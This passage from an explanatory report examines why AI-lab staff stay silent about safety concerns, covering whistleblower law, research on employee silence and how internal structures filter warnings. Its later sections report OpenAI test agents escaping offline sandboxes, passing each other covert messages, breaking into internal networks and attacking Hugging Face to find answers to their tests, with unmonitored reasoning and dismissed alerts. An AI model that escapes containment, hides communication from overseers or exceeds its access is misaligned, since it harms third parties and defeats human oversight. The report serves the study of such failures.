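OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected the right to make such reports, and that it had already removed nondisparagement terms from its departure process. The reply did not settle whether the earlier agreements had been legal. The 2024 exit release made an exception for rights that the law does not let anyone sign away. The whistleblowers may have had other agreements in mind, or may have thought that an ordinary reader would learn very little from such a general exception.

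The Republican senator Charles Grassley (2024), whose office had given the letter to reporters, followed up on the complaint on 1 August by asking Sam Altman for the revised agreements. He also asked how many employees had sought permission since 2023 to disclose information to federal authorities, and how many SEC investigations the company had faced. No outcome of the complaint is publicly known. The SEC usually keeps an investigation confidential unless it brings a case, so its silence is poor evidence that the agreements were lawful.

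### What a stock-market listing adds

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the law behind Rule 21F-17, also lets employees sue over retaliation. In 2018 the Supreme Court limited that right to people who had reported to the SEC before the company punished them. An employee who tells only her manager about a suspected fraud therefore cannot sue under the Act.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 gives staff of listed companies additional protection. It forbids these companies to retaliate against employees for reporting suspected shareholder fraud or violations of SEC rules to a federal agency, a member of Congress or a supervisor. Employees cannot sign this protection away, but they have only 180 days to file a complaint with the Labor Department.

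The Act has protected Anthropic's staff since the company listed in November 2026. It will protect OpenAI's staff if that company lists, but the confidential draft filing OpenAI made in June is not enough. Google DeepMind belongs to a listed group, and the Act also covers subsidiaries whose results appear in the parent's accounts. But US courts have generally refused to apply the Act to people who work abroad, which excludes the staff in London.

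A listed lab also has more opportunities to mislead investors, because it has to publish regular reports about its business and its risks. If the engineer's lab told shareholders that it monitored every test of its agents, she could report her concern to her manager as suspected fraud. But if the annual report accurately warned that monitoring was incomplete, she would have no fraud to report, even though the tests would be just as dangerous.

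### Would a court have enforced OpenAI's clause?

OpenAI withdrew its nondisparagement clause before any court had ruled on it. The former employee at METR had received advice that the agreement was probably unenforceable, and good arguments support that view.

A contract generally needs each side to give something. An employer can impose new terms on people who want to keep their jobs, because it is free to dismiss them at any time. But an employee has already earned her vested equity, so letting her keep it gives her nothing in return for a new promise.

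The clause also came as a surprise. Employees who agreed when they joined to sign a general release had arguably not agreed to a lifelong ban on criticism. Another argument is that California law bars employers from demanding a release in exchange for wages they already owe, though lawyers dispute whether equity counts as wages.

OpenAI could have replied that the equity was always conditional. The holding company's agreement required a release in a form acceptable to the company, and courts presume that people have read what they sign. On this view, the employee accepted the condition at the start, in return for the job and the equity. Many American companies choose Delaware law for such agreements, and Delaware's courts have been receptive to similar reasoning. In January 2024 the state's Supreme Court let the financial firm Cantor Fitzgerald withhold payments from former partners who had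 joined competitors, because they had agreed to that condition.

OpenAI could also have fixed the exchange by giving the employee something small in return. Courts rarely ask whether the two sides of a bargain are worth the same, so a promise not to criticise the employee might have been enough. Researchers with several job offers would find it harder than most workers to persuade a judge that they had no power to negotiate.

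The surprise argument seems the strongest, because a right to choose the wording of a release does not obviously include a right to add a different kind of promise. But if the engineer had signed and then criticised OpenAI, her expected loss would have been $250,000 before legal fees, even with an 80% chance of winning in court.

### Two gaps

The table below shows which of these laws would protect the engineer from dismissal. It assumes she works in California for a publicly traded lab, manages nobody and speaks only for herself.

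| She tells | The lab lied to shareholders about its monitoring | The lab broke no law |
|---|---|---|
| Her manager | Labor Code, Sarbanes-Oxley | None |
| The SEC | Labor Code, Sarbanes-Oxley, Dodd-Frank | None |
| An outside researcher | None | None |
| A reporter | None | None |

The right-hand column shows the gap in protection for lawful but dangerous practices. The boundary is a little unclear, because an employee needs only a reasonable belief that someone broke the law. If one of the lab's agents got into another company's system, the engineer could point to computer-crime statutes. Those statutes generally require intent, so the lab might have committed no crime, but her belief could still be reasonable. She would have much less to point to before a break-in, when a warning would be most useful.

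The bottom two rows leave out researchers and the press even when the lab has committed fraud. Boeing dismissed two auditors who had told a newspaper about weaknesses in the company's financial controls, and in 2011 a federal appeals court held that Sarbanes-Oxley does not protect leaks to the media.

This second gap became a public argument in October 2026 because the three safety researchers dismissed by OpenAI had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety group. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research organisation LawAI, had no firm opinion on the dismissals because he did not know what the three had shared or with whom. But *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) quotes his view that no law he knew of protected disclosures to such groups, and that they "probably shouldn't be" protected. He wrote that existing law protects Californian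 whistleblowers from dismissal when they report to the government or inside the company.

Bullock gave no reasons in that post, though he and Arnold had earlier warned about staff passing trade secrets to competitors. A government agency has a legal duty to protect the information it receives, but an outside group may not. The risk is real for an AI lab, since some of the information in OpenAI's investigation reportedly concerned the architecture of its infrastructure, which would interest anyone trying to break in.

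Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, by contrast, called the dismissals "outrageous", wrote that OpenAI appeared to be firing whistleblowers, and promised to demand transparency from the company. He did not claim that a statute protected the three. The right-to-warn letter had already argued more broadly that employees need to be able to go to the public when no other channel works.

Events in 2026 gave that case some support. OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German wiki site, and the company reportedly knew for months but disclosed it only after independent researchers found out. If an employee had told such researchers earlier, the delay would have been shorter, but California's Labor Code would not have stopped OpenAI from firing her for it.

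Bullock's position is most convincing for technical secrets that an agency could assess just as well, and less so for the engineer's fact that nobody watches two thirds of the tests. A competitor would gain almost nothing from that fact, and an outside researcher could quickly tell her whether it mattered. His position also relies on an agency that can act on what it hears, and he and Arnold had found the US government's powers badly inadequate.

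## Why do employees keep quiet when no rule stops them?

The engineer does not need a statute to raise the matter with her own team. She could ask at Monday's meeting why nobody watches two thirds of the tests without breaking any contract. Still, there is a fair chance she would say nothing. Management researchers have studied this kind of silence for decades, mostly in hospitals, restaurants, factories and offices. They call it employee voice when someone who could have stayed silent speaks up about a problem or suggests an improvement.

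### Silence as a shared habit

Morrison and Milliken (2000), in *Organizational silence*, use the title phrase to mean the widespread withholding of concerns by people in an organisation. They wanted to explain why most of a workforce keeps quiet, not just a few shy people. Their explanation starts with senior managers, and they retold it for general readers in *Sounds of Silence*. Many managers dislike criticism, especially from below, and believe that disagreement is a sign of trouble, so they ask for few opinions and react badly to the ones they get. Employees discuss what they have seen and conclude that speaking up is dangerous or pointless. The managers then hear no objections and may take that for agreement.

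Gossip can make speaking up look more dangerous than it is. If someone criticises a plan and later misses a promotion, colleagues may decide that the criticism was the reason, even if the other candidate was better. They repeat the story, and people who have never had a bad experience themselves learn to be careful.

Morrison and Milliken proposed the theory in their 2000 article but did not test it there. In the shorter version, they cite an *Industry Week* survey of 845 line managers, in which only 29% of first-level supervisors thought their organisation encouraged employees to express opinions openly. That result fits the theory, but it does not show that managers' fear of criticism caused it.

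### What people hold back, and the reasons they give

Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 full-time employees in fields such as finance, consulting and pharmaceuticals who were also studying part time for a business degree. Of these, 34 had at least once felt unable to raise something important with their bosses. Only about half of the 40 were generally comfortable speaking up in their current job.

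They most often kept quiet about the poor performance of a colleague or boss, which 15 people mentioned. Fourteen had kept quiet about faulty processes or possible improvements, and eight about ethics or fairness. Several found it easier to discuss their own tasks than the wider organisation. The engineer's concern is of the kind that is harder to raise. The tests are hers, but another team probably runs the monitoring, so pointing out the gap means criticising colleagues' work.

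Most people gave more than one reason for their silence:

| Reason | People, out of 40 |
|---|---|
| Their own inexperience or junior rank | 13 |
| Getting a bad name, such as "troublemaker" | 12 |
| A hierarchy or culture closed to criticism | 12 |
| Damaging a relationship they relied on | 11 |
| It would make no difference | 10 |
| Punishment, such as losing a job or promotion | 9 |
| Hurting or embarrassing someone else | 8 |
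| An unsupportive boss | 8 |

Fewer people mentioned punishment than damage to their reputation or relationships, though the three are hard to separate in practice. Milliken and colleagues suggest that once someone is known as a troublemaker, others trust them less and leave them out of discussions. The employee then finds it harder to get help with their work, does it less well and misses promotions. A law against retaliation would offer little protection in such a case, because nobody decided to punish the employee.

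The sample is small and came from four classes at one university, so the percentages are weak evidence about workers in general, and a difference of one or two people between rows isn't meaningful. The interviews are more useful for showing the variety of reasons people gave.

Later researchers built questionnaires around such motives. *International Differences in Employee Silence Motives* (Knoll, Götz and colleagues, 2021) tested one in 21 languages on 8,222 employees in 33 countries. The questionnaire measures four motives, any of which could keep the engineer quiet in the Monday meeting. She might fear the consequences, have given up on anyone listening, want to protect the colleague who set up the monitoring, or suspect that whoever points out the gap will have to fix it.

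### Why a better team can report more errors

In the 1990s Amy Edmondson, a Harvard researcher, set out to show that well-run hospital units make fewer drug errors. She found the opposite, according to *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, Psych Safety's summary of her 1996 paper. She studied eight units in two teaching hospitals. Over six months, medical investigators looked for drug errors by reading patients' charts, visiting the units every day and collecting confidential reports. Separately, 159 nurses, doctors and pharmacists filled in a survey about their unit.

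Hospital units that rated their nurse manager highly had more detected errors. The correlation was 0.74, where 1 would mean that the two rankings matched perfectly. Detected error rates ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 per thousand patient days.

Edmondson's explanation was that the investigators could count only the errors they found, and staff in the better-led units hid fewer errors. Suppose one ward makes 20 errors in a month and its nurses disclose 15, while another makes 30 and its nurses disclose six. The first ward is safer, but it has more than twice as many errors on record.

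Two further results support this explanation. A second researcher, who had seen neither the survey nor the error counts, observed the units and ranked them by how openly staff discussed mistakes. His ranking closely matched the error rates, with one unit clearly out of place. The manager's rating also had a correlation of 0.79 with errors known only because somebody volunteered them. The correlation was 0.31 for errors that also turned up in the charts, where staff had less control over what the investigators saw, and with eight units that is too weak to distinguish from chance. Edmondson could not measure how many errors the units actually made, so her data don't show whether the more open units were also safer.

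Edmondson later called the difference between such units psychological safety. *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (Edmondson, 1999) defines it as a team's shared belief that its members can take interpersonal risks, such as admitting an error or disagreeing. A team whose members get on well may still lack it, because they may be reluctant to spoil the mood by disagreeing.

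This time Edmondson studied a furniture manufacturer with about 5,000 employees, about as many as Anthropic had when it went public. She asked 427 members of 51 teams to rate statements such as "It is safe to take a risk on this team" and to rate how often their team asked for feedback, discussed errors and tried new methods. The two sets of answers had a correlation of 0.80. Part of that could come from contented people answering everything favourably, so she also asked managers outside each team who received its work. The members' sense of safety still had a correlation of 0.60 with the managers' ratings of how well the team learned, and 0.47 with their ratings of its performance.

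A survey taken at one time cannot show whether teams learn because people feel safe or people feel safe because the work is going well. The differences between teams are easier to interpret, since all of them worked for the same company. Edmondson had also seen differences between units at the hospitals. A nurse in one unit said you were never afraid to tell the nurse manager about a mistake, while a nurse in another unit of the same hospital said, "You get put on trial!" A statement about the culture of a whole AI lab may therefore be wrong about the team where the engineer works.

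### Rules that nobody wrote down

Employees may say very little even to a manager who never punishes anyone. *Implicit Voice Theories* (Detert and Edmondson, 2011) reports four studies of people's unexamined beliefs about when speaking up is risky or improper. Detert and Edmondson first interviewed employees at a large corporation, who held back even suggestions meant to help the company, and then used surveys to see how widely people held the same beliefs. A short summary, *Implicit voice theories* (From the pages, 2012), lists five beliefs that helped explain silence beyond what other known factors explained.

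Each of the five would close off one of the engineer's options:

- The boss identifies with the way things are done now, so criticism of the monitoring is criticism of him. She does not tell her manager.
- One should have solid data or a solution before speaking. She waits, although solid data would mean a model that had already broken out.
- One should not go over the boss's head. That excludes the board.
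- One should not embarrass the boss in public. That excludes the all-staff meeting.
- Speaking up harms a career. She drops the matter.

An employee may keep quiet without ever feeling frightened. Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut* quotes Detert and Edmondson's observation that people sometimes experience their reluctance as "a sense of inappropriateness" rather than as intense fear. This makes the beliefs behind their silence hard to correct. An employee who is afraid of her manager may change her mind after seeing him thank a critic, but one who thinks it rude to criticise him in front of others may admire his patience and still keep quiet.

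### How managers rate people who challenge them

The belief about careers has some basis in fact. *The Risks and Rewards of Speaking Up* (Burris, 2012) compared challenging voice, which aims to change how things are done, with supportive voice, which defends how things are done. The first of its three studies, as summarised in the Institute for Public Relations' *Upward Communication*, used data from 281 restaurant managers and their supervisors. People who spoke up in challenging ways more often got poor performance ratings, and people who spoke up in supportive ways got better ones.

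That result alone would not prove much, because people who are bad at their jobs may also complain more. In the second study, 45 business students and professionals therefore played a manager and read about an employee who either challenged or supported current practice. They rated the challenger as less loyal, more threatening and a poorer performer, and were less willing to adopt the challenger's ideas. In the third study, 51 teams of four undergraduates planned the supply of a bookshop chain, and members who voiced challenges again received lower ratings and less support from the leader.

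Burris et al. (2022), however, cite a line of studies in which employees who speak up get better ratings. The two findings are compatible if those studies counted mostly helpful suggestions. The engineer would probably improve her standing by offering to write a better log viewer. Complaining that the tests are unsafe challenges a senior colleague's decision and would likely lower her rating, though the experiments are too artificial to show by how much.

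### Fear and futility

Fear is the expectation that speaking up will bring harm, and futility is the expectation that it will achieve nothing. A manager can produce fear by shouting at critics, or futility by thanking them warmly and changing nothing.

Fear of dismissal and doubt that anyone will act affect the engineer's decision in different ways. Suppose closing the gap is worth $200,000 to her, and she would lose $750,000 of unvested equity if the lab dismissed her. If she thinks the chance of dismissal is 4%, speaking up costs her $30,000 on average, so it is worthwhile only if it has more than a 15% chance of closing the gap. If the lab convinces her that the chance of dismissal is 1%, she needs a chance of success of just under 4%. But if she is certain that nobody will act, she has no reason to speak even when there is no risk of dismissal.

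People who are asked why they held something back cite futility somewhat more often than fear. *Is Fear the Only Reason Employees Don't Speak Up at Work?* (Lean Blog, 2015) quotes a *Harvard Business Review* passage on the 2009 Cornell National Social Survey, in which 26% of respondents had withheld ideas or information about problems because they thought speaking up was pointless and 20% because they feared personal consequences. The same passage reports that in one large multinational, futility was 1.8 times as common as fear as a reason for withholding ideas from a direct supervisor. Detert, Burris and Harrison, apparently using the Cornell data, point out that these people were withholding ordinary suggestions as well as allegations of wrongdoing.

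Fear is a much stronger predictor of silence than doubt that speaking up will help. *Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work* (Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan, 2021), a meta-analysis of 162 papers, compared psychological safety with perceived impact, which is the belief that speaking up can change something. According to Psych Safety's piece of the same title, psychological safety accounted for 85% of the differences in silence that the model could explain, and perceived impact for 11%. For voice, meaning speaking up, perceived impact accounted for 67% and psychological safety for 28%. The model leaves much of the difference between people unexplained.

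Voice and silence can have different causes. On any single issue a person either speaks or doesn't, but over a year the same engineer might raise thirty problems and keep quiet about two. Sherf and colleagues found a correlation of only −0.15 between how much people speak up and how much they hold back, so one is a very poor guide to the other. A lab whose staff argue all day in internal chat channels could still have many people keeping quiet about their most serious worry.

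The meta-analysis had data on silence from only about 12,500 respondents, compared with about 50,000 for voice. Some of the link with fear may also come from the questionnaires, because a person who feels unsafe will naturally agree with a statement about keeping quiet out of fear. A six-month follow-up survey found the same pattern and no sign that silence had caused the low sense of safety. *When Is Silence Golden*, a separate meta-analysis of 63,134 employees in 168 samples, also linked silence mainly to factors such as psychological safety, and voice mainly to factors such as freedom in one's work. It probably includes many of the same studies, so it only partly confirms the findings.

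Employees seem to withhold everyday suggestions more often because they expect no result than because they are afraid. When a concern could anger someone powerful, as the engineer's could, the evidence suggests that fear is the stronger obstacle. But even if her lab made her feel safe, she might still keep quiet if it had ignored the last three people who complained.

Employee silence is also associated with burnout. *Associations between burnout, employee silence and voice* (Lainidi, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) pooled 84 studies with 34,975 participants and found a correlation of 0.36 between burnout and a combined measure of more silence and less speaking up. Either might cause the other, since hiding a worry is tiring and tired people avoid arguments. Research from 2026 listed by Psych Safety includes a study by Einola, Hekkala and Nordbäck of voice, silence and the growth of a toxic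 culture in a technology company, and a paper by Cangiano on whether psychological safety can go too far.

### Seven worried people who each feel alone

Employees can also stay quiet because they misjudge what their colleagues think. In pluralistic ignorance, most members of a group privately hold a view, but each thinks few others share it.

Suppose seven of the ten people on the engineer's team, including her, worry about the unwatched tests. The manager asks whether anyone has concerns, and nobody speaks. Before the meeting, the engineer thought it equally likely that six of her nine colleagues shared her worry or that only one did. She also assumed that a worried colleague would speak up half the time.

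Suppose a worried employee hears no colleague speak up, and she assumes that each worried colleague has a 1 in 2 chance of staying quiet. If six colleagues were worried, the chance that all six would stay quiet is 1 in 64. If only one was worried, the chance of silence is 1 in 2, which is 32 times as high. If she first thought the two cases equally likely, she should now put the chance that six are worried at 1 in 33, or about 3%. She therefore expects about one colleague to agree with her, when in fact six do. The other six reason the same way and reach the same conclusion.

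Her arithmetic is correct, but she overestimated how candid her colleagues are. She kept quiet despite being worried, so she had good reason to suspect others might do the same. If she had assumed a worried colleague speaks up only 5% of the time, the silence would have lowered her estimate only from 50% to 44%.

If one colleague spoke up and the rest stayed quiet, the engineer would raise her estimate from 3% to only 16%, because she would still assume that worried people speak up half the time, and the others' silence would make the speaker look like an exception. An anonymous poll would help much more, since it would show seven worried people at once.

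It is less clear how often pluralistic ignorance, the mistaken belief that others don't share one's view, occurs at work. Of the 34 people who had kept quiet in the interviews by Milliken and colleagues, 26 said that colleagues knew about the problem and were also uncomfortable raising it. These 26 did not feel alone, often because they had talked with colleagues in private. Pluralistic ignorance could have affected at most the other eight, some of whom were simply unsure what their colleagues thought. Most of the group would have learned nothing new from a poll of staff, though their bosses would have.

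### Are AI lab staff different?

The people in these studies mostly had ordinary jobs. AI researchers are scarce and earn far more, and many joined a lab because they care about safety. Each difference could make them more outspoken, but the evidence is mixed.

Having scarce skills probably makes it easier for AI lab employees to speak up. NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don't Speak Up* reports that Morrison, See and Pan found feeling powerless to be a key part of why employees stay silent, based on a laboratory experiment, a survey of healthcare workers and a survey across many industries. A researcher with three job offers has less reason to feel powerless. But her power comes from being able to leave, and leaving may mean giving up unvested equity and the access she needs to follow the problem. A junior engineer whom another lab would gladly hire may still feel she has no influence over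 a release date.

High pay seems to have less effect on employees' silence than one might think. Some Selected Stories' *Debunking Four Myths about Employee Silence* reports that a study of 439 full-time employees by Detert and colleagues found no statistical difference in withholding by gender, education or income. A sample of that size is unlikely to include many people with millions of dollars in equity, so it can't settle the question for AI labs, but the finding does count against the idea that well-paid professionals are naturally candid.

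Technology workers are not especially outspoken either. MIT Sloan Management Review's *When Employees Speak Up, Companies Win* describes a survey of 6,000 employees in a Microsoft business unit, which resembles an AI lab more than a hospital or a restaurant does. The survey covered whether they spoke up to their managers on 15 topics, including their own assignments, the company's strategy and how it treated people. About 17.5% said they did not speak up at all, though some of them may have had no complaints. Only 13.6% spoke up on more than ten topics. Most of the others who spoke up kept to a few topics, typically related to their own jobs.

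Caring about safety is the hardest of the three to assess. Most of the research concerns remarks that nobody required, but people who test models for dangers report them as part of their job. They may well speak up more than these studies would predict, at least about their own tests. A strong moral motive should also make them more willing to accept bad consequences for themselves.

The same motive can keep her quiet, though. If she believes her lab is more careful than its rivals, she may worry that a complaint will slow it down and help a worse company win. Such silence protects the group, like the prosocial silence that Knoll and colleagues measure, and she may feel good about it. People who share a mission may also trust each other too much to check. The engineer might assume that colleagues who care so much about safety would have noticed if nobody was watching the tests.

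The unspoken demand for solid data is also unusually hard to meet when the concern is AI risk. A nurse who sees the wrong drug in a drip can point to the label, but the engineer has only a gap in the logs and no harm to show. Her colleagues are researchers who have learned to distrust claims without measurements. Morrison and Milliken also expected silence to be more common in highly competitive environments, and AI is one of the most competitive industries.

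This suggests that the reasons for keeping quiet apply to AI labs better than the percentages do. Well-paid people with strong convictions can still be afraid, think speaking up is futile, or misjudge their colleagues. But figures such as 26% or 85 in 100 come from people with much less money at stake and much smaller dangers to report, and there is no good reason to apply them to OpenAI or Anthropic.

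### The disputes that never happen

Public disputes don't show how common silence is at the labs, because a person who says nothing leaves no complaint, email or dismissal for a journalist to find. Morrison and Milliken noted that even managers inside a silent organisation often fail to recognise what is happening.

Two hypothetical labs each have 100 employees with a serious worry. At the first lab, 40 of them raise it internally, managers ignore ten of these, and two of the ten go to a reporter. At the second, only four raise their worry, managers ignore one, and that person gives up. The public sees two scandals at the first lab and none at the second, although 60 people kept quiet at the first and 96 at the second. The hospital units with the most open staff looked worse for much the same reason.

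A third lab, where managers fixed every problem staff brought to them, would also have no scandals, so an outsider reading the news could not tell it apart from the second.

The people who appear in public disputes are also unusual. Daniel Kokotajlo was willing to risk most of his family's wealth, which few people would do. Accounts like his are good evidence of how a company treated one critic, but they provide very little evidence about the colleagues who had the same doubts, signed the papers and moved to another job.

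Anonymous surveys can reach some of those colleagues, but an employee who is afraid to speak in a meeting may also distrust a questionnaire from the company. Only 55% of the staff in Edmondson's hospital units returned hers. Her investigators also read the charts, which suggests a better approach of finding the problems independently and then checking who already knew. For example, an outside auditor who found 20 gaps in a lab's monitoring could ask the staff in confidence which ones they had noticed. If they had noticed 15 and reported three, they had kept quiet about 12 of the 15, or 80%. That figure would still leave out gaps that the auditor missed or that employees were unwilling to admit they had seen.

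## How do internal forums, teams and publication review filter safety concerns?

If the engineer does tell her manager that nobody watches two thirds of the tests, her concern still has to reach someone who can stop the tests. It might not, because the people who would understand it may not read the logs, staff may have nowhere to discuss it, there may be no team responsible for it, or a manager may decide that the release date matters more. If concerns have to go through four people, and each passes on seven in ten of those they hear, only about 24% would reach the top.

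### Who may see the evidence

AI labs often let staff see only what their own project requires. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI called its version of this "information tenting". While the company was developing o1, an early model that reasoned at length before answering, employees could discuss it in shared offices only with people OpenAI had admitted to the project. Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who left that summer, wrote on his blog that OpenAI was very secretive and had several Slack workspaces (sets of internal chat channels), each with its own permissions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on a podcast in 2023 that his company also limited how many people knew its most valuable technical discoveries.

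The labs have good reasons for this. In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and copied details of its technology from a staff discussion forum, The New York Times reported the following year. In July 2026 researchers at the security firm Hacktron said they had used an Anthropic model to find a way into OpenAI's systems. One of them thought the flaw could have let him read everything OpenAI's staff wrote to each other on Slack, according to 凤凰网's *美媒：OpenAI AI失控前已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (2026). The threat can also come from the models: that month, OpenAI's own agents broke into part of its internal network and could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring tool, Sabin reported in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (2026).

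But restricted access can separate two facts that are alarming only together. The engineer knows that two thirds of the tests run unwatched, and a colleague on another project knows that the next model is far better than the last at finding software flaws. If neither may read the other's documents, the engineer worries a little about the unwatched tests, the colleague assumes that someone is watching them, and nobody has enough information to object.

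Restricting who knows about a project can also exclude the staff who are supposed to raise concerns about it. In 2018 The Intercept reported that Google had told only a few hundred of its 88,000 employees about Dragonfly, a plan for a censored search engine in China. Yonatan Zunger, an engineer who had reviewed the plan's privacy risks, told the site that the executive in charge did not think security, privacy and legal staff should be able to question his decisions. Google replied that it had consulted many privacy and security engineers, and it later dropped the project. An AI lab that keeps a new model secret could exclude its safety staff in the same way.

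### Where staff can argue

OpenAI had a reputation for open argument. French-Owen wrote that nearly all its work took place on Slack. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, the three safety researchers it dismissed in October 2026, wrote that until then they could raise safety concerns and disagree openly, and that the company had encouraged them to consult independent safety organisations. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, their letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, they added that their former colleagues were now afraid to do either because nobody knew where the limits were.

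Praise from people whom a company has just fired is usually strong evidence, but this praise is a little weaker because the three were defending themselves by saying that they had followed the norms of the time, and more open norms would strengthen that defence. They also worked directly on safety, and one of them was in discussions with board members and senior executives, so a junior engineer on a product team might have described the company differently.

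Google's main forum was TGIF, a weekly meeting where any employee could question the founders and senior managers. When executives discussed Dragonfly there in August 2018, someone passed their remarks to a New York Times reporter, who posted them online during the meeting. In November 2019 the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, made TGIF monthly and limited it to products and business strategy. He wrote that people were coordinating to share its conversations outside the company, and that only about a quarter of staff watched, down from 80% a decade earlier. Even if both reasons were sincere, the change gave staff fewer chances to ask him awkward questions in front of colleagues.

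Less is public about debate at Anthropic, and much of it comes from Amodei himself. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in early 2026, he said that he spoke to the whole company every two weeks and wrote frankly to staff on Slack. In one such message, leaked to WIRED in July 2025, he explained why Anthropic would seek investment from Gulf states even though he expected the money to enrich dictators. The message suggests that he discusses uncomfortable matters with staff, but each leak gives a chief executive a reason to write less frankly.

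A forum also does not oblige anyone to act. If the engineer posts her worry in a channel with 3,000 members, forty colleagues may add a thumbs-up and each assume that whoever runs the monitoring has read it. Many people at an open company can thus see a concern without anyone being assigned to address it.

### The warning before the Hugging Face incident

Two OpenAI employees did get a concern very like the engineer's to the top of the company. It later became news because of an attack on the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. Agents that were supposed to work alone and offline found a way onto the internet and left each other messages in an internal software store. About 700 of them then took part in the attack, looking for answers to their test questions.

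The warning became public on 29 September, when Sheera Frenkel, Dustin Volz and Dylan Freedman reported it in The New York Times. The Straits Times reprinted the story as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). Months before the attack, the two employees had emailed top executives with concerns that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing, either to judge how capable they were or to keep them secure. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. Business Standard's reprint under the same title (2026) adds that OpenAI took no extra security measures, according to the two employees.

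The reporters saw the emails, so their account of the exchange does not depend on anyone's memory, but the claim that nothing changed comes only from the employees. They also said staff had raised similar worries for months, including about possible flaws in the software OpenAI used for everyday security, and that the company had ignored them or acted too slowly.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company takes every safety report seriously and has internal channels for them. According to 凤凰网, he said it was improving its practices, recognised that it needed to move faster, and had slowed some development. His remarks do not contradict the employees' account. Greg Casar and other House Democrats had earlier asked OpenAI about the incident. Its 31 August reply did not mention the warning, according to their October letter, which Constantin (2026) described in *OpenAI whistleblowers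 and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*.

Hindsight can give the two employees too much credit, because a company with thousands of staff receives many warnings and journalists look for the ones that came true. The public accounts also do not specify which tests the emails were about. Still, this warning was unusually close to what went wrong. OpenAI admitted in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the monitors that read its models' written reasoning had not been running on the tests in question. It estimated that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face, and Constantin reported that the lead was over 30 hours in a later replay. Those figures probably overstate how well the monitors would have worked at the time, because OpenAI had improved them using what it learned from the incident. Even so,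 they suggest that the measure the employees were asking for might have worked.

### How a release date wins

The executives could have answered as they did without being reckless. Suppose extending the monitoring would delay the engineer's lab by a week and cost it $20 million. Her manager thinks there is a 1% chance of a break-in, which would cost the lab $500 million and its victims $3 billion. The lab's expected loss from going ahead without the delay is $5 million, so a manager who counts only the lab's money would go ahead. If the manager also counts the victims' losses, the expected loss is $35 million and the delay is worth it.

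The two outcomes also feel different to the manager who has to choose. Everyone can see a missed launch, and colleagues will ask who caused it. If the manager skips the monitoring, there is a 99% chance that nothing happens and nobody asks about it.

OpenAI had faced the same complaint in July 2024, when The Washington Post reported that staff had squeezed the safety tests of GPT-4o, released that May, into about a week. The Post also reported that the company had sent out invitations to the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. A spokesperson said that OpenAI had not cut corners but that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

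David Robinson, who said he had led the writing of the safety reports for OpenAI's major launches, thought the problem was more fundamental than any single deadline. He resigned in the autumn of 2026 after three and a half years and argued in The Atlantic that OpenAI's trial-and-error approach "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow as the models do. OpenAI responded that it continues to improve its safety measures, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026).

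Safety concerns do sometimes outweigh release dates. After the incident, OpenAI paused part of its training, at what it called significant cost. On 28 September it announced that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because researchers had raised safety concerns. By then there had been a public disaster, and another break-in would have embarrassed the company far more than a late product.

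### Signs that nobody put together

There were other chances to prevent the attack besides the two emails. The agents left traces for weeks, and different groups of staff noticed some of them. The table combines accounts from OpenAI, Sabin, and Jackson and Ford's *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What staff noticed | What happened next |
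|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using the improvised message board, and agents on the internet against the rules | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, which responders traced to the message board | On-call staff decided that the test did not need to stop |
| 4 July | An outage hit the software store that held the board | OpenAI opened a security incident the next day. Security staff later rebuilt the store, which wiped the board, and the tests resumed |
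| 19 July | An alert flagged unusual use of credentials | Staff began stopping the tests, eight days after the attack on Hugging Face |

More than six weeks passed between the first sighting and the attack. OpenAI has not explained why the team that saw the board in May did not get word to the security leaders. There is no sign that anyone tried to silence the team. It may not have understood what it had seen, or may have thought reporting it was somebody else's job. A researcher might see an agent leaving a note in a software store as a curiosity, while a security engineer might see it as an intrusion.

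The alert of 27 June is a reason not to rely on monitoring alone. The monitoring tool worked and the responders found the message board, but the test continued because the people on duty saw no need to stop it.

Under a rule OpenAI has since adopted, on-call staff should pause the activity when the most severe alerts go off, unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June, by contrast, someone needed a reason to stop the test. OpenAI also promised clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it, which strongly suggests that staff had been unsure about all of these.

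At the same time, OpenAI reportedly split up its Preparedness team, which had assessed models for catastrophic dangers, and gave senior staff in other teams responsibility for areas such as biology and cybersecurity. The company denied disbanding the team and called the staff cuts part of a "streamlining process" before its stock-market listing, according to Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team*. Spreading the work may bring it closer to the engineers who build the models, but responsibility for a concern that spans two areas, such as an agent that is both misbehaving and hacking, may be split between two people.

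Outsiders could examine only part of this history. OpenAI let three researchers from METR and Redwood Research investigate the models' behaviour for six days, and limited them to events between 26 June and 13 July, which excluded the sighting in May. Jackson and Ford accept that the size of the task may have justified limits, but object that the company chose both the investigators and what they saw. An investigation of the models also could not explain why the executives had answered the two employees as they did.

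### Jan Leike and the team that was short of computers

A team can be responsible for a problem and still lack the resources to work on it. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people, and promised it, over four years, a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, both left OpenAI in May 2024, within hours of each other.

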